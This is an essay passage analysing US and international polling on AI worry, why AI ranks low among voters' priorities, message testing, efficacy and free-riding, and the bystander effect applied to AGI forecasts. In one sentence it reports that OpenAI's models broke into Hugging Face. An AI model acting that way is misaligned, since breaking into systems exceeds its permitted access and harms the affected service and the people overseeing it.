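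The public's near-term forecasts were close to the specialists'. The longest such time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began in April, and the public's median forecast for the end of the year was 3 hours, compared with 3.4 for the experts and 3.5 for the superforecasters. If the horizon kept growing by 1.5 hours every eight months or so, it would reach eight hours in spring 2029. If it kept doubling at the rate the public expected for 2026, it would reach eight hours around the end of 2027. The public's date of 2037 is later than either, so exponential growth bias can't account for it alone. Even someone who assumed linear growth should have given an earlier year.

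People may expect progress to stall soon, or they may have answered the two questions separately without noticing that the answers were hard to reconcile. (The medians may also come from different people, so no individual need be inconsistent.) If people did answer the questions separately, a survey text that gives them one more date is unlikely to have much effect, because they have no settled forecast for it to change.

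### How much one short text can tell us

One possible explanation for Menon and Zhang's null result on policy is that the text was too weak. For example, if fully accepting a 2030 forecast raised a person's support for limits on automation by 30 points, an enormous effect, but the text persuaded only one reader in ten, average support would rise by 3 points. An experiment of this size would probably not detect that. The experiment measures the effect of being told a forecast, so if few people believe it, the results don't show what they would do if they did.

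Zhang's earlier experiments suggest that weak information isn't the whole explanation, because the information in those experiments did change people's beliefs about automation. They make it more likely that many people's policy views are fixed, or depend on things a forecast doesn't address. Someone who opposes a basic income because she thinks it would discourage work may keep opposing it whether automation comes in 2030 or 2060.

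Earlier exposure might also explain the result. By March 2024, ChatGPT had been in the news for more than a year, so people in the control group may already have heard similar forecasts. If that were the explanation, people who knew least should respond most, but in the experiment on self-interest and regulation, people with more technological knowledge responded most. That is only one experiment, and its participants read about effects on jobs rather than timelines.

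Distrust is harder to tell apart from good sense. Nora already knows that some experts expect AGI within a few years and others expect it in several decades. If a survey tells her that experts predict 2030, she learns only that such a forecast exists, which she would have assumed anyway. Because a researcher chose the date at random, she is about equally likely to see it whether or not AGI is coming by 2030, so by the rule for updating odds she should hardly change her mind. Menon and Zhang's respondents who did the same were not underreacting to the evidence, although they might still be underreacting to the many other things they could have learned about AI.

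An experiment to test whether people ignore good evidence would have to show them such evidence. It could present a forecaster's past record, or the best models' results over several years, and ask participants for a forecast before and after. It could then ask about policies, and repeat the questions some months later to see whether any change had lasted. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that their survey can't track changes in the same people over time, and that they did not test how credible people find expert forecasts.

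Experiments can also make people look more responsive than they are, partly because respondents give the topic their full attention for a few minutes, which voters almost never do during an election campaign. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues note in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (2025) that much of the research asks respondents to imagine losing their jobs to AI, which can heavily shape their answers. They point to Andrew Yang, who built his 2020 US presidential campaign around technological unemployment and failed to win over many voters.

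The fieldwork took place in March 2024, when GPT-4 was still among the best models and had a time horizon of a few minutes. By late 2026, much more evidence would support the same text, so it might persuade more respondents. But the control group would have seen the same news, which would leave less for the text to add. A new experiment could therefore find an even smaller effect than Menon and Zhang did, although the public had become much more worried.

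## Why widespread worry about AI ranks low among public concerns

Most Americans say they are worried about AI when pollsters ask about it, but hardly any mention it when asked to name the country's biggest problem. In an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 people in late September 2026, 64% of adults said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a Quinnipiac University poll released on September 30, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

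Every month the polling company Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers offer no list of answers. In September, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living, 11% the economy in general and 10% immigration. Gallup has no category for AI. The nearest one, "advancement of computers/technology", got 1% in August and September, and less than 0.5% in each of the three months before.

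Even that small rise may not be real, because one or two extra people could account for it. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 people in July, so five people would be less than 0.5%, while six would round up to 1%.

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) covers both worry and priorities in one survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted in late May and early June. It found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% of all voters thought extinction likely without putting AI in their top two, about 2% did both. So roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely had AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else. I calculated these percentages from rounded figures, so the true gap could be somewhat larger or close to zero. Either way, thinking that AI will probably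 cause human extinction seems to make very little difference to how highly a voter ranks it as an issue.

### What each kind of question measures

People who may not have thought about AI all week can easily say they are worried when a pollster asks about it. Their answers depend heavily on the wording. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival", but someone who puts the risk at 1% could say that too. In October, a poll for ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked how high various risks were, and only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. When The Argument asked whether extinction was likely, 27% said it was. The three polls took place within about five months, so most of the difference probably comes from the questions.

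Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February, 16% chose "not sure" and only 2% said "too slowly". In AP-NORC's poll, the three answers about pace accounted for almost everyone, and 8% said "too slowly", some of whom may have been unsure. In all these polls, many more people think AI is moving too fast than too slowly, including one by Blue Rose Research (2026), with 57% and 2%. The one-point difference between the shares saying "too fast" in Pew's February poll (63%) and AP-NORC's September poll (64%) does not show a trend.

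Some prompted answers may not reflect settled opinions. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) describes a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in which 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If more than half also thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, as the title suggests, at least a tenth of the sample must have called both outcomes likely. Both could happen, since people could destroy humanity with an AI less intelligent than they are. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Still, I suspect many respondents considered each statement separately and agreed that it sounded possible.

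Prompted questions are more useful for tracking change if the wording stays the same. In September, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March. Between the two polls, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slowdown. Perhaps few people heard about these events, or those who did saw little connection to their daily lives.

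Gallup's open question better shows which problems people think of unprompted, but even serious concerns can score low on it. In September, crime, terrorism and the environment (including climate change) each got 1%, the same as technology. Cancer and other diseases got less than 0.5%, which doesn't mean Americans are unconcerned about cancer. The question also asks about problems facing the country "today", so someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe in 2035 can truthfully answer "inflation".

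However, respondents can name more than one problem, and September's shares added up to 133%. People who named inflation could also have named AI, but almost none did.

Gallup may also count some fears about AI under other headings. "Robots are taking our jobs" could go under unemployment, and "Congress lets AI companies do what they like" could go under the government. In September, however, unemployment and jobs got only 1%, and "other non-economic" problems got 5%. Even if all those answers had been about AI, the total including technology would have been only about 7%. The government category could contain many more complaints about AI, but it was 32% in January and 30% in September, so there is no sign that the summer's AI news increased it.

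AI also ranks low outside the United States, although the evidence is thinner. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, so the low ranking doesn't seem to reflect enthusiasm.

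Gallup also asked about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries to name, in their own words, the most important problem. The economy came first worldwide, named by a median of 23% of adults, according to Semafor's *Economic worries top list of world’s concerns, report finds* (2026). Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) notes that the United States was one of only nine countries where politics came first. But Gallup's *The World’s Most Important Problem* (2026) groups the answers into 12 broad categories, which are too coarse to show how many people had AI in mind.

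### Limited worry and competing problems

One proposed explanation is that people can worry about only so much, so as one concern grows, others shrink. Psychologists call this the finite pool of worry. If this were the main reason AI ranks low, people would become less worried about AI as they became more worried about money.

In the autumn of 2026, Americans were worried about both the economy and AI. Ipsos' *Latest U.S. opinion polls* (2026) reports that its consumer sentiment index fell to 45.2 in a survey from September 25 to October 1, its lowest level since October 2011 and slightly below its pandemic low of May 2020. In an AP-NORC survey from almost the same week, 64% of adults said AI was developing too quickly. A survey that Gallup (2026) runs with Bentley University also found that attitudes toward AI had worsened that year, after improving for two years. These figures give no evidence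 that people have a fixed pool of worry, but they are not a clean test, because AI might be one of the things making people gloomy about the economy, and then both worries would rise together.

There is a clearer limit on how many problems people can name in answer to one question. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who rated the economy as poor rose from 11% in March 2020 to 39% in April, and the share who thought it was getting worse rose from 47% to 74%. Yet the share who named an economic issue as the most important problem was 13% in both months. People were still worried about the economy, but presumably named the pandemic because it seemed more pressing. Likewise, people could be worried about AI but rarely name it as the most important problem because other problems seem more pressing.

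A related explanation is that immediate costs such as rent and groceries crowd AI out. If so, people should mention technology more in months when they mention the economy less. Mentions of economic problems fell to 25% in February 2026 and 28% in July, but technology stayed below 0.5% both times. It reached 1% in August, when economic problems were at 38%, their highest level of the year so far. The technology figures are too small to support a firm conclusion, but mentions of AI do not seem to rise when mentions of the economy fall. In February, mentions of immigration rose instead, to 20%.

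The cost of living also makes up a smaller share of the concerns competing with AI than the explanation suggests. In September, more than twice as many people named the government as named inflation. Many of the competing concerns are political disputes that Americans already argue about every day, while AI has only recently become an issue in major campaigns, mainly through data centers.

This ranking could change. According to Gallup, the share of Americans naming an economic issue as the country's most important problem rose from 17% in January 2007 to 86% in February 2009, after the financial crisis. On Metaculus, 96 forecasters estimated that 11.7% of Americans would consider AI or the advancement of computers/technology the most important problem in January 2028. They evidently expected a large rise in less than two years, to a share between those of immigration and inflation in September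 2026.

### Testing messages about jobs, children and extinction

People might rank AI higher if they heard about a different danger. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 American adults to find out which would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk (human extinction), inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

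Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk got the lowest score overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth out of six themes.

This method stops people from calling everything important, which is an advantage over most polls. But the scores are relative, so one theme would come first and another last even if all six were highly persuasive or none persuaded anybody. Suppose jobs messages would get 5% of people to sign a petition and extinction messages 4%. If people could consistently tell which was slightly more compelling, the jobs messages might win by a wide margin, even though a campaign that switched from extinction to jobs would gain only one signature for every hundred people.

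The test also measured what people found compelling on a screen, not whether they signed anything or wrote to anyone. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected their own risk of losing one with political action, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. So the theme that won the test might still produce fewer letters to legislators than its score suggests.

Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so its own score should be fairly precise, but one poorly written message can lower the whole theme's average. This happened to mental health, where "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" scored so badly that it pulled the theme well below the middle. Without it, the theme's average would have been zero, meaning that people picked its messages as the best about as often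 as the worst. A different set of extinction messages might also have scored better, although extinction's low scores in most groups suggest that the wording isn't the only problem.

Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilize the public behind AI regulation, and they take the result to mean that campaigners should talk about jobs and children. That may be good advice, but the test took place before the incidents of summer 2026, and it cannot show why messages about extinction did badly. Many respondents may have found them less compelling because they thought extinction was unlikely, not because of any psychological barrier. In the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll a year later, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, about twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction.

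### Distance, numbers and death

The most familiar proposed barrier is psychological distance. People may respond less to dangers that seem far off in time, unlikely to affect them personally or hard to picture. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose main concern about AI is losing jobs, including his own. He can picture self-driving trucks running on Interstate 35 day and night, but when he talked about AI killing people, he mentioned the film *The Terminator*.

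Some polls support this explanation. Opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% in four months, while views of AI as a whole held steady, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026). A proposed building down the road is about as close as AI gets, though not everyone who opposes one is thinking about AI. The Argument's voters opposed bans on automation in most industries, with software engineering and manufacturing as the exceptions. Those are the two industries that it describes as already the most exposed to AI. (Americans have also argued about lost factory jobs for decades, which could explain manufacturing by itself.)

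But AI isn't distant for everyone who worries about it. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Konduparty (2026), 53% feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. Yet even with a threat this personal, only 1% named unemployment or jobs as the country's most important problem in Gallup's poll the next month. People who fear these job losses may think they are some way off, as Blue Rose Research found of voters in March. But in Menon and Zhang's experiment, giving people an earlier date for transformative AI did not make them more concerned than giving them a later one. Distance probably helps explain why job loss did better than extinction in the message test, but it explains much less about why so few people name AI or jobs in Gallup's poll.

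Another suggestion is that people respond too little to the number of victims. Someone may feel much the same about an accident that kills a thousand people as about one that kills a million. This would make extinction seem less bad than it is relative to smaller harms. The message test is consistent with this explanation, since messages about children did better than messages about everyone, but the themes also differed in how likely, familiar and immediate they seemed. None of these polls isolated the effect of the number of victims. To do that, researchers would have to tell randomly chosen groups about AI accidents that were equally likely and equally immediate but killed different numbers of people, then compare how highly each group ranked AI.

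Insensitivity to large numbers can't be the whole reason why so few of The Argument's 27% ranked AI in their top two. A disaster that kills everyone would kill the respondents, their children and everyone they know, so if they thought it likely to happen soon, self-interest alone should have led them to rank AI high. They may have expected extinction a long time from now, thought that no politician could prevent it, or said "likely" without quite meaning it.

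Trippenbach and colleagues put more weight on people's avoidance of thoughts about death. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive, so they cling to their existing beliefs and dismiss the message. They cite research on other subjects, such as conversations about cancer care, and did not measure whether messages about extinction had this effect.

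Some of their own evidence counts against the theory, because it shows that people don't turn away from death as a subject. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also bring death to mind, got a modest response, but a stronger one than messages about extinction. People in the focus groups kept bringing up two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, as examples of the worst that could happen, and children was one of the two strongest themes. Public searches about AI regulation rose in August 2025, when stories about suicides linked to chatbots were in the news, while searches for "AI extinction" remained very low. A stranger's death may be easier to think about than one's own, so this evidence doesn't refute the theory.

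Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that did influence public opinion. They attribute its success to people having seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembering the Second World War. This is sensible, but it relies on familiarity. If people can face the thought of nuclear war because they can picture it, they may struggle to face extinction by AI because they can't picture it, and fear of death may add little. Researchers could test this with a message in which AI permanently takes control away from people but leaves them alive and comfortable. If it did as badly as the extinction messages, avoidance of death would be an unlikely cause.

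### Putting rent before AI

A low ranking can be sensible. People have good reason to focus on problems they can do something about, even if others are bigger. Suppose Nora's landlord wants another $150 a month, or $1,800 over the next year. If an evening spent looking for alternatives gives her a one-in-three chance of avoiding the increase, that evening is worth $600 to her. Her expected loss from AI in the earlier example was $20,000, so for an evening spent writing to her senator about AI to be worth as much, the letter would have to reduce that loss by 3%. No single letter will do that, so it is reasonable for her to deal with the rent first.

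Rent is also more urgent. Nora could lose her apartment by ignoring it, while she may lose little by putting off thinking about AI until next year, when she will know more. And since Gallup asks about the country's problems today, someone who expects AI to be the bigger problem in 2035 can still reasonably answer "the cost of living."

This defense gets weaker the more danger a person thinks she is in. The Anthropic safety researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% implied a risk of at least about 1% a year. A 40-year-old American's chance of dying from all other causes in a given year is well under 0.5%. If Nora believed the researcher's figure, AI would be the largest threat to her life, and she would need a better reason than an overdue bill for leaving it off her list. She might have one if she thought nothing could reduce the risk. If she merely told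 a pollster that extinction was "likely" and never thought about it again, her ranking may reflect her beliefs better than her answer did.

People can also usually support government action on AI without giving up help with their rent. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. The burden in that question fell mainly on the companies, so the result doesn't show how much people would give up themselves, but inspecting AI laboratories need not raise rents. Rent and AI do compete for Nora's vote when one candidate has the better housing policy and the other has the better AI policy. She may then reasonably choose the candidate who will help with the rent.

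## Believing that nothing one does will matter

People can take a danger seriously and still do nothing because they think nothing they could do would help. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks, said in a story that ran in the Los Angeles Times, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

Psychologists and economists explain this kind of inaction differently. Many psychologists think people find it hard to face a threat when they feel helpless against it. Economists point out that one person's effort often makes too little difference to be worth the trouble, and that people can recognize this calmly.

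### Fear with and without a remedy

In 1975 the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory. According to its later version, people who hear about a threat consider how bad it is, how likely it is to affect them, whether the recommended response would work, and whether they could carry it out. A smoker may believe that cigarettes could kill her and that quitting would save her, but keep smoking because she doesn't think she can quit.

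Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, from 1992, describes what people do when they see no good response to a threat. As *The Social and Psychological Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (2019) summarizes it, people who see little threat may not think about the message any further, however good the remedy. People who see a serious threat and a remedy they can use tend to follow the advice. If they see a serious threat but no remedy they can use, they may reject the advice or even do the opposite. They then manage their fear instead of the danger, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) adds that in this model, people who recognize a threat become afraid only if they doubt they can cope with it.

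Research on frightening messages, mostly about health, supports part of the model. In a 2000 meta-analysis, Witte and Mike Allen found that such messages changed behavior most when they also made a strong case for the remedy, and provoked the most defensiveness when they didn't. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that frightening messages work better with a case for the remedy. But they found that the messages worked without one too, and found no conditions in which they backfired. That is a problem for Witte's model, which predicts a backfire when people are frightened and see no remedy.

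Health campaigns also have an advantage over warnings about AI, because they can usually recommend something that protects the person who does it, such as getting a vaccine. Individuals have no similar way to protect themselves against humans losing control of AI.

The polls fit avoidance better than denial. Most of Quinnipiac's respondents said they were concerned about human survival, which people who had talked themselves out of the danger presumably would not say. Someone avoiding the subject could tell a pollster she was worried and then not think about AI for the rest of the month, but so could someone who was simply busy with other things. To distinguish these two explanations, researchers could give people a frightening message about AI, some with a convincing remedy and some without, and see whether those who got no remedy became less willing to read about AI afterwards.

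### What one vote is worth

A law that made AI safer would protect people whether or not they had campaigned for it, so each person can leave the campaigning to others. Economists call this free-riding. If everyone does it, the law may never pass, even though everyone wants it. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs made the related argument that it can be rational for voters to remain ignorant of the issues, because one vote almost never decides an election and voters therefore gain very little from studying.

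Suppose one candidate for Nora's seat in Congress supports a law that would cut her expected loss from AI by $5,000, from $20,000 to $15,000, and the other opposes it. Another 300,000 people will vote, and Nora thinks the first candidate is equally likely to get any number of their votes between 45% and 55%. That makes about 30,000 possible totals, and only one is an exact tie, so her vote has about a 1-in-30,000 chance of deciding the seat. If there is also a 1-in-50 chance that the seat decides whether the law passes, her vote has about a 1-in-1.5-million chance of deciding the law. Multiplying that chance by the $5,000 reduction makes her vote worth about a third of a cent to her.

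Nora also has to find out which candidate supports the law. If she guesses, she is as likely to vote for the candidate who opposes it, so on average her vote doesn't make the law more likely to pass. If ten hours of reading would give her an 80% chance of choosing correctly, the reading is worth about a fifth of a cent.

A letter may do slightly better. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites the theory of critical mass, in which collective action needs a minimum number of people or amount of money to start. Suppose 2,000 letters would change the mind of Nora's representative, and she thinks the number of other letters could be anything up to 10,000. Her letter then has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being the deciding one and, with the same 1-in-50 chance that the seat matters, is worth one cent. If she knows the total will be between 1,900 and 2,100, it is worth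 50 cents. Her reason to write depends heavily on how many other people she expects to write.

The sums are very different if she cares about other people. If the law were worth an average of $100 to each of 100 million Americans, her vote would be worth about $6,700 to them. Even if she valued a stranger's dollar at only one cent of her own, voting for the right candidate would be worth $67 to her, and the ten hours of reading would be worth $40. The $67 could easily justify an hour at the polling station, but $4 an hour might not justify the reading. All these figures are invented, and the chance of a tie would be far lower in a safe seat. The example still shows that a vote can be worth casting even when the voter is right that it will do nothing for her.

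The incentive to free-ride also applies to immigration, abortion and gun control, yet many people march, donate and write letters about those issues. If people do less about AI, something other than free-riding must explain the difference.

### Whether any party would act

One possible difference is that many voters can't tell which party to support on AI. In Nora's example, her vote mattered only because the candidates disagreed about the law. If she thought both were equally unlikely to pass it, she would expect her vote to make no difference to AI policy, even if it decided the election.

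In AP-NORC's September poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Even among people who identified with a party, only about half thought their own party was better on AI. NBC News had found much the same in a poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March (The Washington Times, 2026). In that poll, 33% said neither party was good at dealing with AI and 24% said the two were about the same, while 20% preferred the Republicans and 19% the Democrats (The Greek Courier, 2026).

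Voters may be less indifferent than these answers suggest. In an April Fox News (2026) poll, 51% said the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said the Republicans would, so almost everyone picked a party. Many voters who trust neither party probably still have a slight preference, which is enough to choose between two candidates.

Voters seem to see less difference between the parties on AI than on older issues. In a survey of 1,330 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 24% said Kamala Harris and Donald Trump would have done about the same job on AI, compared with 7% on immigration, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*. This could help explain why worry about AI has so little effect on votes, although most respondents saw a difference between Harris and Trump.

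Most Americans also have little faith in the government as a whole to manage AI. In a CBS News (2026) poll of 2,064 adults in May, two-thirds thought that government policy certainly or probably would not make sure AI is used appropriately. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI and 59% had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*.

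This distrust was already common in 2023, when 39% of voters were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly. By January 2026, the share had fallen to 36%. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes voters as increasingly doubtful, while Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, reporting the same poll, calls their view largely consistent, which better describes a three-point change.

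People can also distrust the government without feeling powerless. CBS asked what government policy will do, not whether public pressure could change it. A voter who thinks the government will act only under public pressure has a reason to apply it. In the Annenberg survey, 65% of respondents, and 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI, so evidently many people still want it to do more. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said the public was "waiting to see what politicians will do".

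### Measuring efficacy directly

Few studies have asked people whether they think their own actions could affect how AI develops. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, argued in its funding bid *How to mobilize people on AI risk* that AI campaigners have no empirical evidence on which strategies work. The group was seeking money to produce such evidence, but little published research contradicts its claim.

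The closest figures on this belief are about personal use of AI. In Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans’ lives*, a majority said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. The Verge Today's *Pew research americans want ai out of their personal lives* puts that majority at 57% and reports that 61% wanted more control. These figures don't measure whether people think they can influence AI development. Someone may control which chatbots she uses and still have no influence over what OpenAI builds next.

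People do act on AI when they can act alone. In a June survey of 2,055 British adults, 42% said they deliberately limit how much AI they use, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026). Efficacy theories would predict this, since anyone can limit their own use without waiting for others to join in. But most did it because of privacy and security concerns, so the survey is weak evidence of how they would respond to a forecast of catastrophe or mass unemployment.

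Research on climate change gives a better idea of whether beliefs about efficacy matter. *Efficacy, Action and Support for Reducing Climate Change Risks* (2018) reports that the more people believed that they, the government or people acting together could make a difference, the more they supported reducing the risks, even after controlling for ideology and beliefs about what causes climate change. But the support could come first, since people who already support a policy have a motive to believe it works.

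An online experiment with about 6,000 people, reported in *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023), avoids that problem. Learning about the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate law of 2022, raised participants' belief that the government responds to citizens by only 0.07 standard deviations and had no effect on their climate advocacy. Watching a short fictional story about campaigners, loosely presented as the background to the law, raised that belief by 0.5 standard deviations. It also increased the number of people who looked up climate marches by 54% and donations to lobbying organizations by 19%.

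So a successful law may do little to convince people that action works if they don't see how citizens helped to pass it. A story can show them, but it can also make them hopeful or angry, and Page and colleagues think that both emotions and beliefs may explain its effect. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much people would do if they only became more confident that action works.

A larger experiment gives a reason to doubt that believing one's actions won't matter is the main obstacle. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the second of their two studies, each chatbot used one of eight strategies, including one that stressed the impact of taking action. All eight raised the share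 who signed, by between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

The strategy of stressing impact was not among the top three, the lowest of which raised signing by 20.6 points. The least effective strategy, giving facts about the issue, raised it by 16.2 points, so stressing impact did at most 4.4 points better. If doubts about impact had held most people back, the strategy that addressed those doubts should have stood out from the others.

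However, Hackenburg and colleagues gave everyone a petition to sign, which took only a name, an email address and a few clicks. That removed much of the difficulty that someone like Theusch has in finding anything to do. One of the top strategies used "implementation intentions", or plans for exactly when and how to act, and raised signing by 21.2 points. People may need a clear next step more than an argument that the step will matter.

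### Local fights that people can win

If people hold back because they think they can't make a difference, a concrete, local and winnable campaign should attract more of them than a distant one. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two examples. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to a London protest in February 2026, its biggest ever. Around the same time, a petition against a proposed data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project.

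This fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it. Marching takes most of a day, while signing takes a minute, so a fairer test would compare two petitions or two marches. People also hear more about local petitions that succeed than about those that fail. The residents of a small town may also have signed because the building would affect their water and electricity bills, whether or not they expected to win.

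The post also describes a trial in which Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on the index, job losses 58 and extinction 14. The post lists anger, harm that is happening now and concern for others as what moved people to act. Efficacy isn't on that list, though environmental harms may also have seemed easier to do something about.

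Nearness is therefore a serious rival explanation, but it doesn't always produce a response either. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments in which a personalized AI simulation made distant risks feel closer than an expert's description did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Yet attitudes toward policy moved by only 0.16 standard deviations when the topic was science funding, compared with 0.54 when it was the cybersecurity of satellites. Neither experiment concerned the risks of AI, and the two topics may have differed in more than closeness.

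To separate the effect of living near a project from the effect of believing one can stop it, researchers could ask people who live near a proposed data center to sign a petition against it. They could tell residents of one town that the council has yet to decide, and residents of another that the permit is final, provided this is true. Both groups would live equally close to the proposed site, so if far fewer people signed where the permit was final, the likely reason would be that they thought signing wouldn't matter.

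Success in local campaigns might not carry over to larger ones. Activists got San Francisco and other cities to ban facial recognition, but Waging Nonviolence (2025) argues that such campaigns have remained scattered and not grown into a movement about the wider risks of AI. But people can gain confidence by watching others act. *The Cost of Climate Action* (2024) cites research in which climate marches strengthened bystanders' belief that people could achieve something together.

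If a town blocks a data center and the company builds it in the next state, the residents who wanted to keep it out of their town have still succeeded. A resident who also wanted to slow AI down may not have slowed it at all. She could be right to think that she can affect what gets built in her town but not how fast AI advances.

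## Taking other people's calm as a sign of safety

People may decide there is nothing to march about if everyone around them carries on as usual, just as seeing others march may persuade them that marching works. Psychologists have studied how people judge danger by one another's reactions since at least 1968, when Bibb Latané and John Darley ran an experiment in which they filled a room with smoke.

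### The smoke-filled room

Latané and Darley asked students to fill in questionnaires in a small room, some alone and some in groups of three. After a few minutes, the researchers let white smoke in through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror. According to CNM's psychology textbook, the smoke thickened until it filled the room.

In an experiment by Latané and Darley, smoke entered a room where students were filling out forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it, according to a Macmillan textbook. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), who applied the experiment to AI in his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, writes that only 10% reported it when they sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke and went back to their forms. Latané and Darley also ran eight groups of three real participants, and someone reported the smoke in only three of those groups,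 according to CNM.

If each member of those groups had behaved like a student alone, there would have been about a 98% chance (1 − 0.25³) that at least one would report the smoke. Someone reported it in three of the eight groups, which is roughly what we would expect if each person had a 15% chance of doing so. Eight groups is a small sample, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

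Latané and Darley thought that people who are unsure what they are seeing look at the others, see that they are calm, and conclude that there is no danger. The others look calm because they are doing the same thing. In interviews afterwards, students who hadn't reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many took it for steam or vapor from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. Katja Grace (2021), who helps run the AI Impacts surveys, quotes these interviews in *Beyond fire alarms*, her reply to Yudkowsky.

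Students who were alone also noticed the smoke sooner, typically within five seconds, while the first person in a group took about 20. Latané and Darley suggested that people around others keep their eyes on their work to avoid seeming to stare.

Embarrassment is another possible explanation, since people don't want to be seen running from harmless steam. But it can't account for an earlier experiment in which participants heard someone in another room having what sounded like a seizure. Macmillan reports that 85% of those who thought they were the only listener tried to help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it. The supposed listeners couldn't see the participant, who therefore had little reason to fear looking foolish. FORRT's *Bystander Effect* describes Latané and Darley's explanation, diffusion of responsibility, in which each person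 assumes that someone else will intervene. People may well assume the same about AI, because they know that companies and governments employ specialists to worry about it.

### Yudkowsky's missing alarm

Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for many years, thought the main problem was embarrassment. He argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, and he couldn't remember one ever going off because of a real fire. Yet people who would sit through smoke walk out when an alarm sounds. Because everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else hears it (this is called common knowledge), nobody looks foolish for leaving.

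He suspected that many people who say AGI is too uncertain to act on are really afraid of acting before others do, and he suggested a way to check. Nora, the payroll accountant, gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2035. She could imagine that everyone else also gives 40% and thinks it sensible to retrain at that probability. If retraining now seems obvious to her, uncertainty about AGI wasn't what held her back, because she is just as uncertain in the imagined world. If she still thinks the course is a waste of $6,000, she wasn't waiting for other people's approval. The check isn't perfect, since wide agreement might also be evidence that the course is worth taking.

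Yudkowsky predicted that nothing short of AGI itself would act as a fire alarm for AI. As evidence, he cited inventors who misjudged how close they were. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. These cases are hand-picked, and people have also expected technologies decades too early. But Yudkowsky's claim was that a breakthrough feels fifty years away to anyone who doesn't yet see how to achieve it, whether it is really two years away or fifty.

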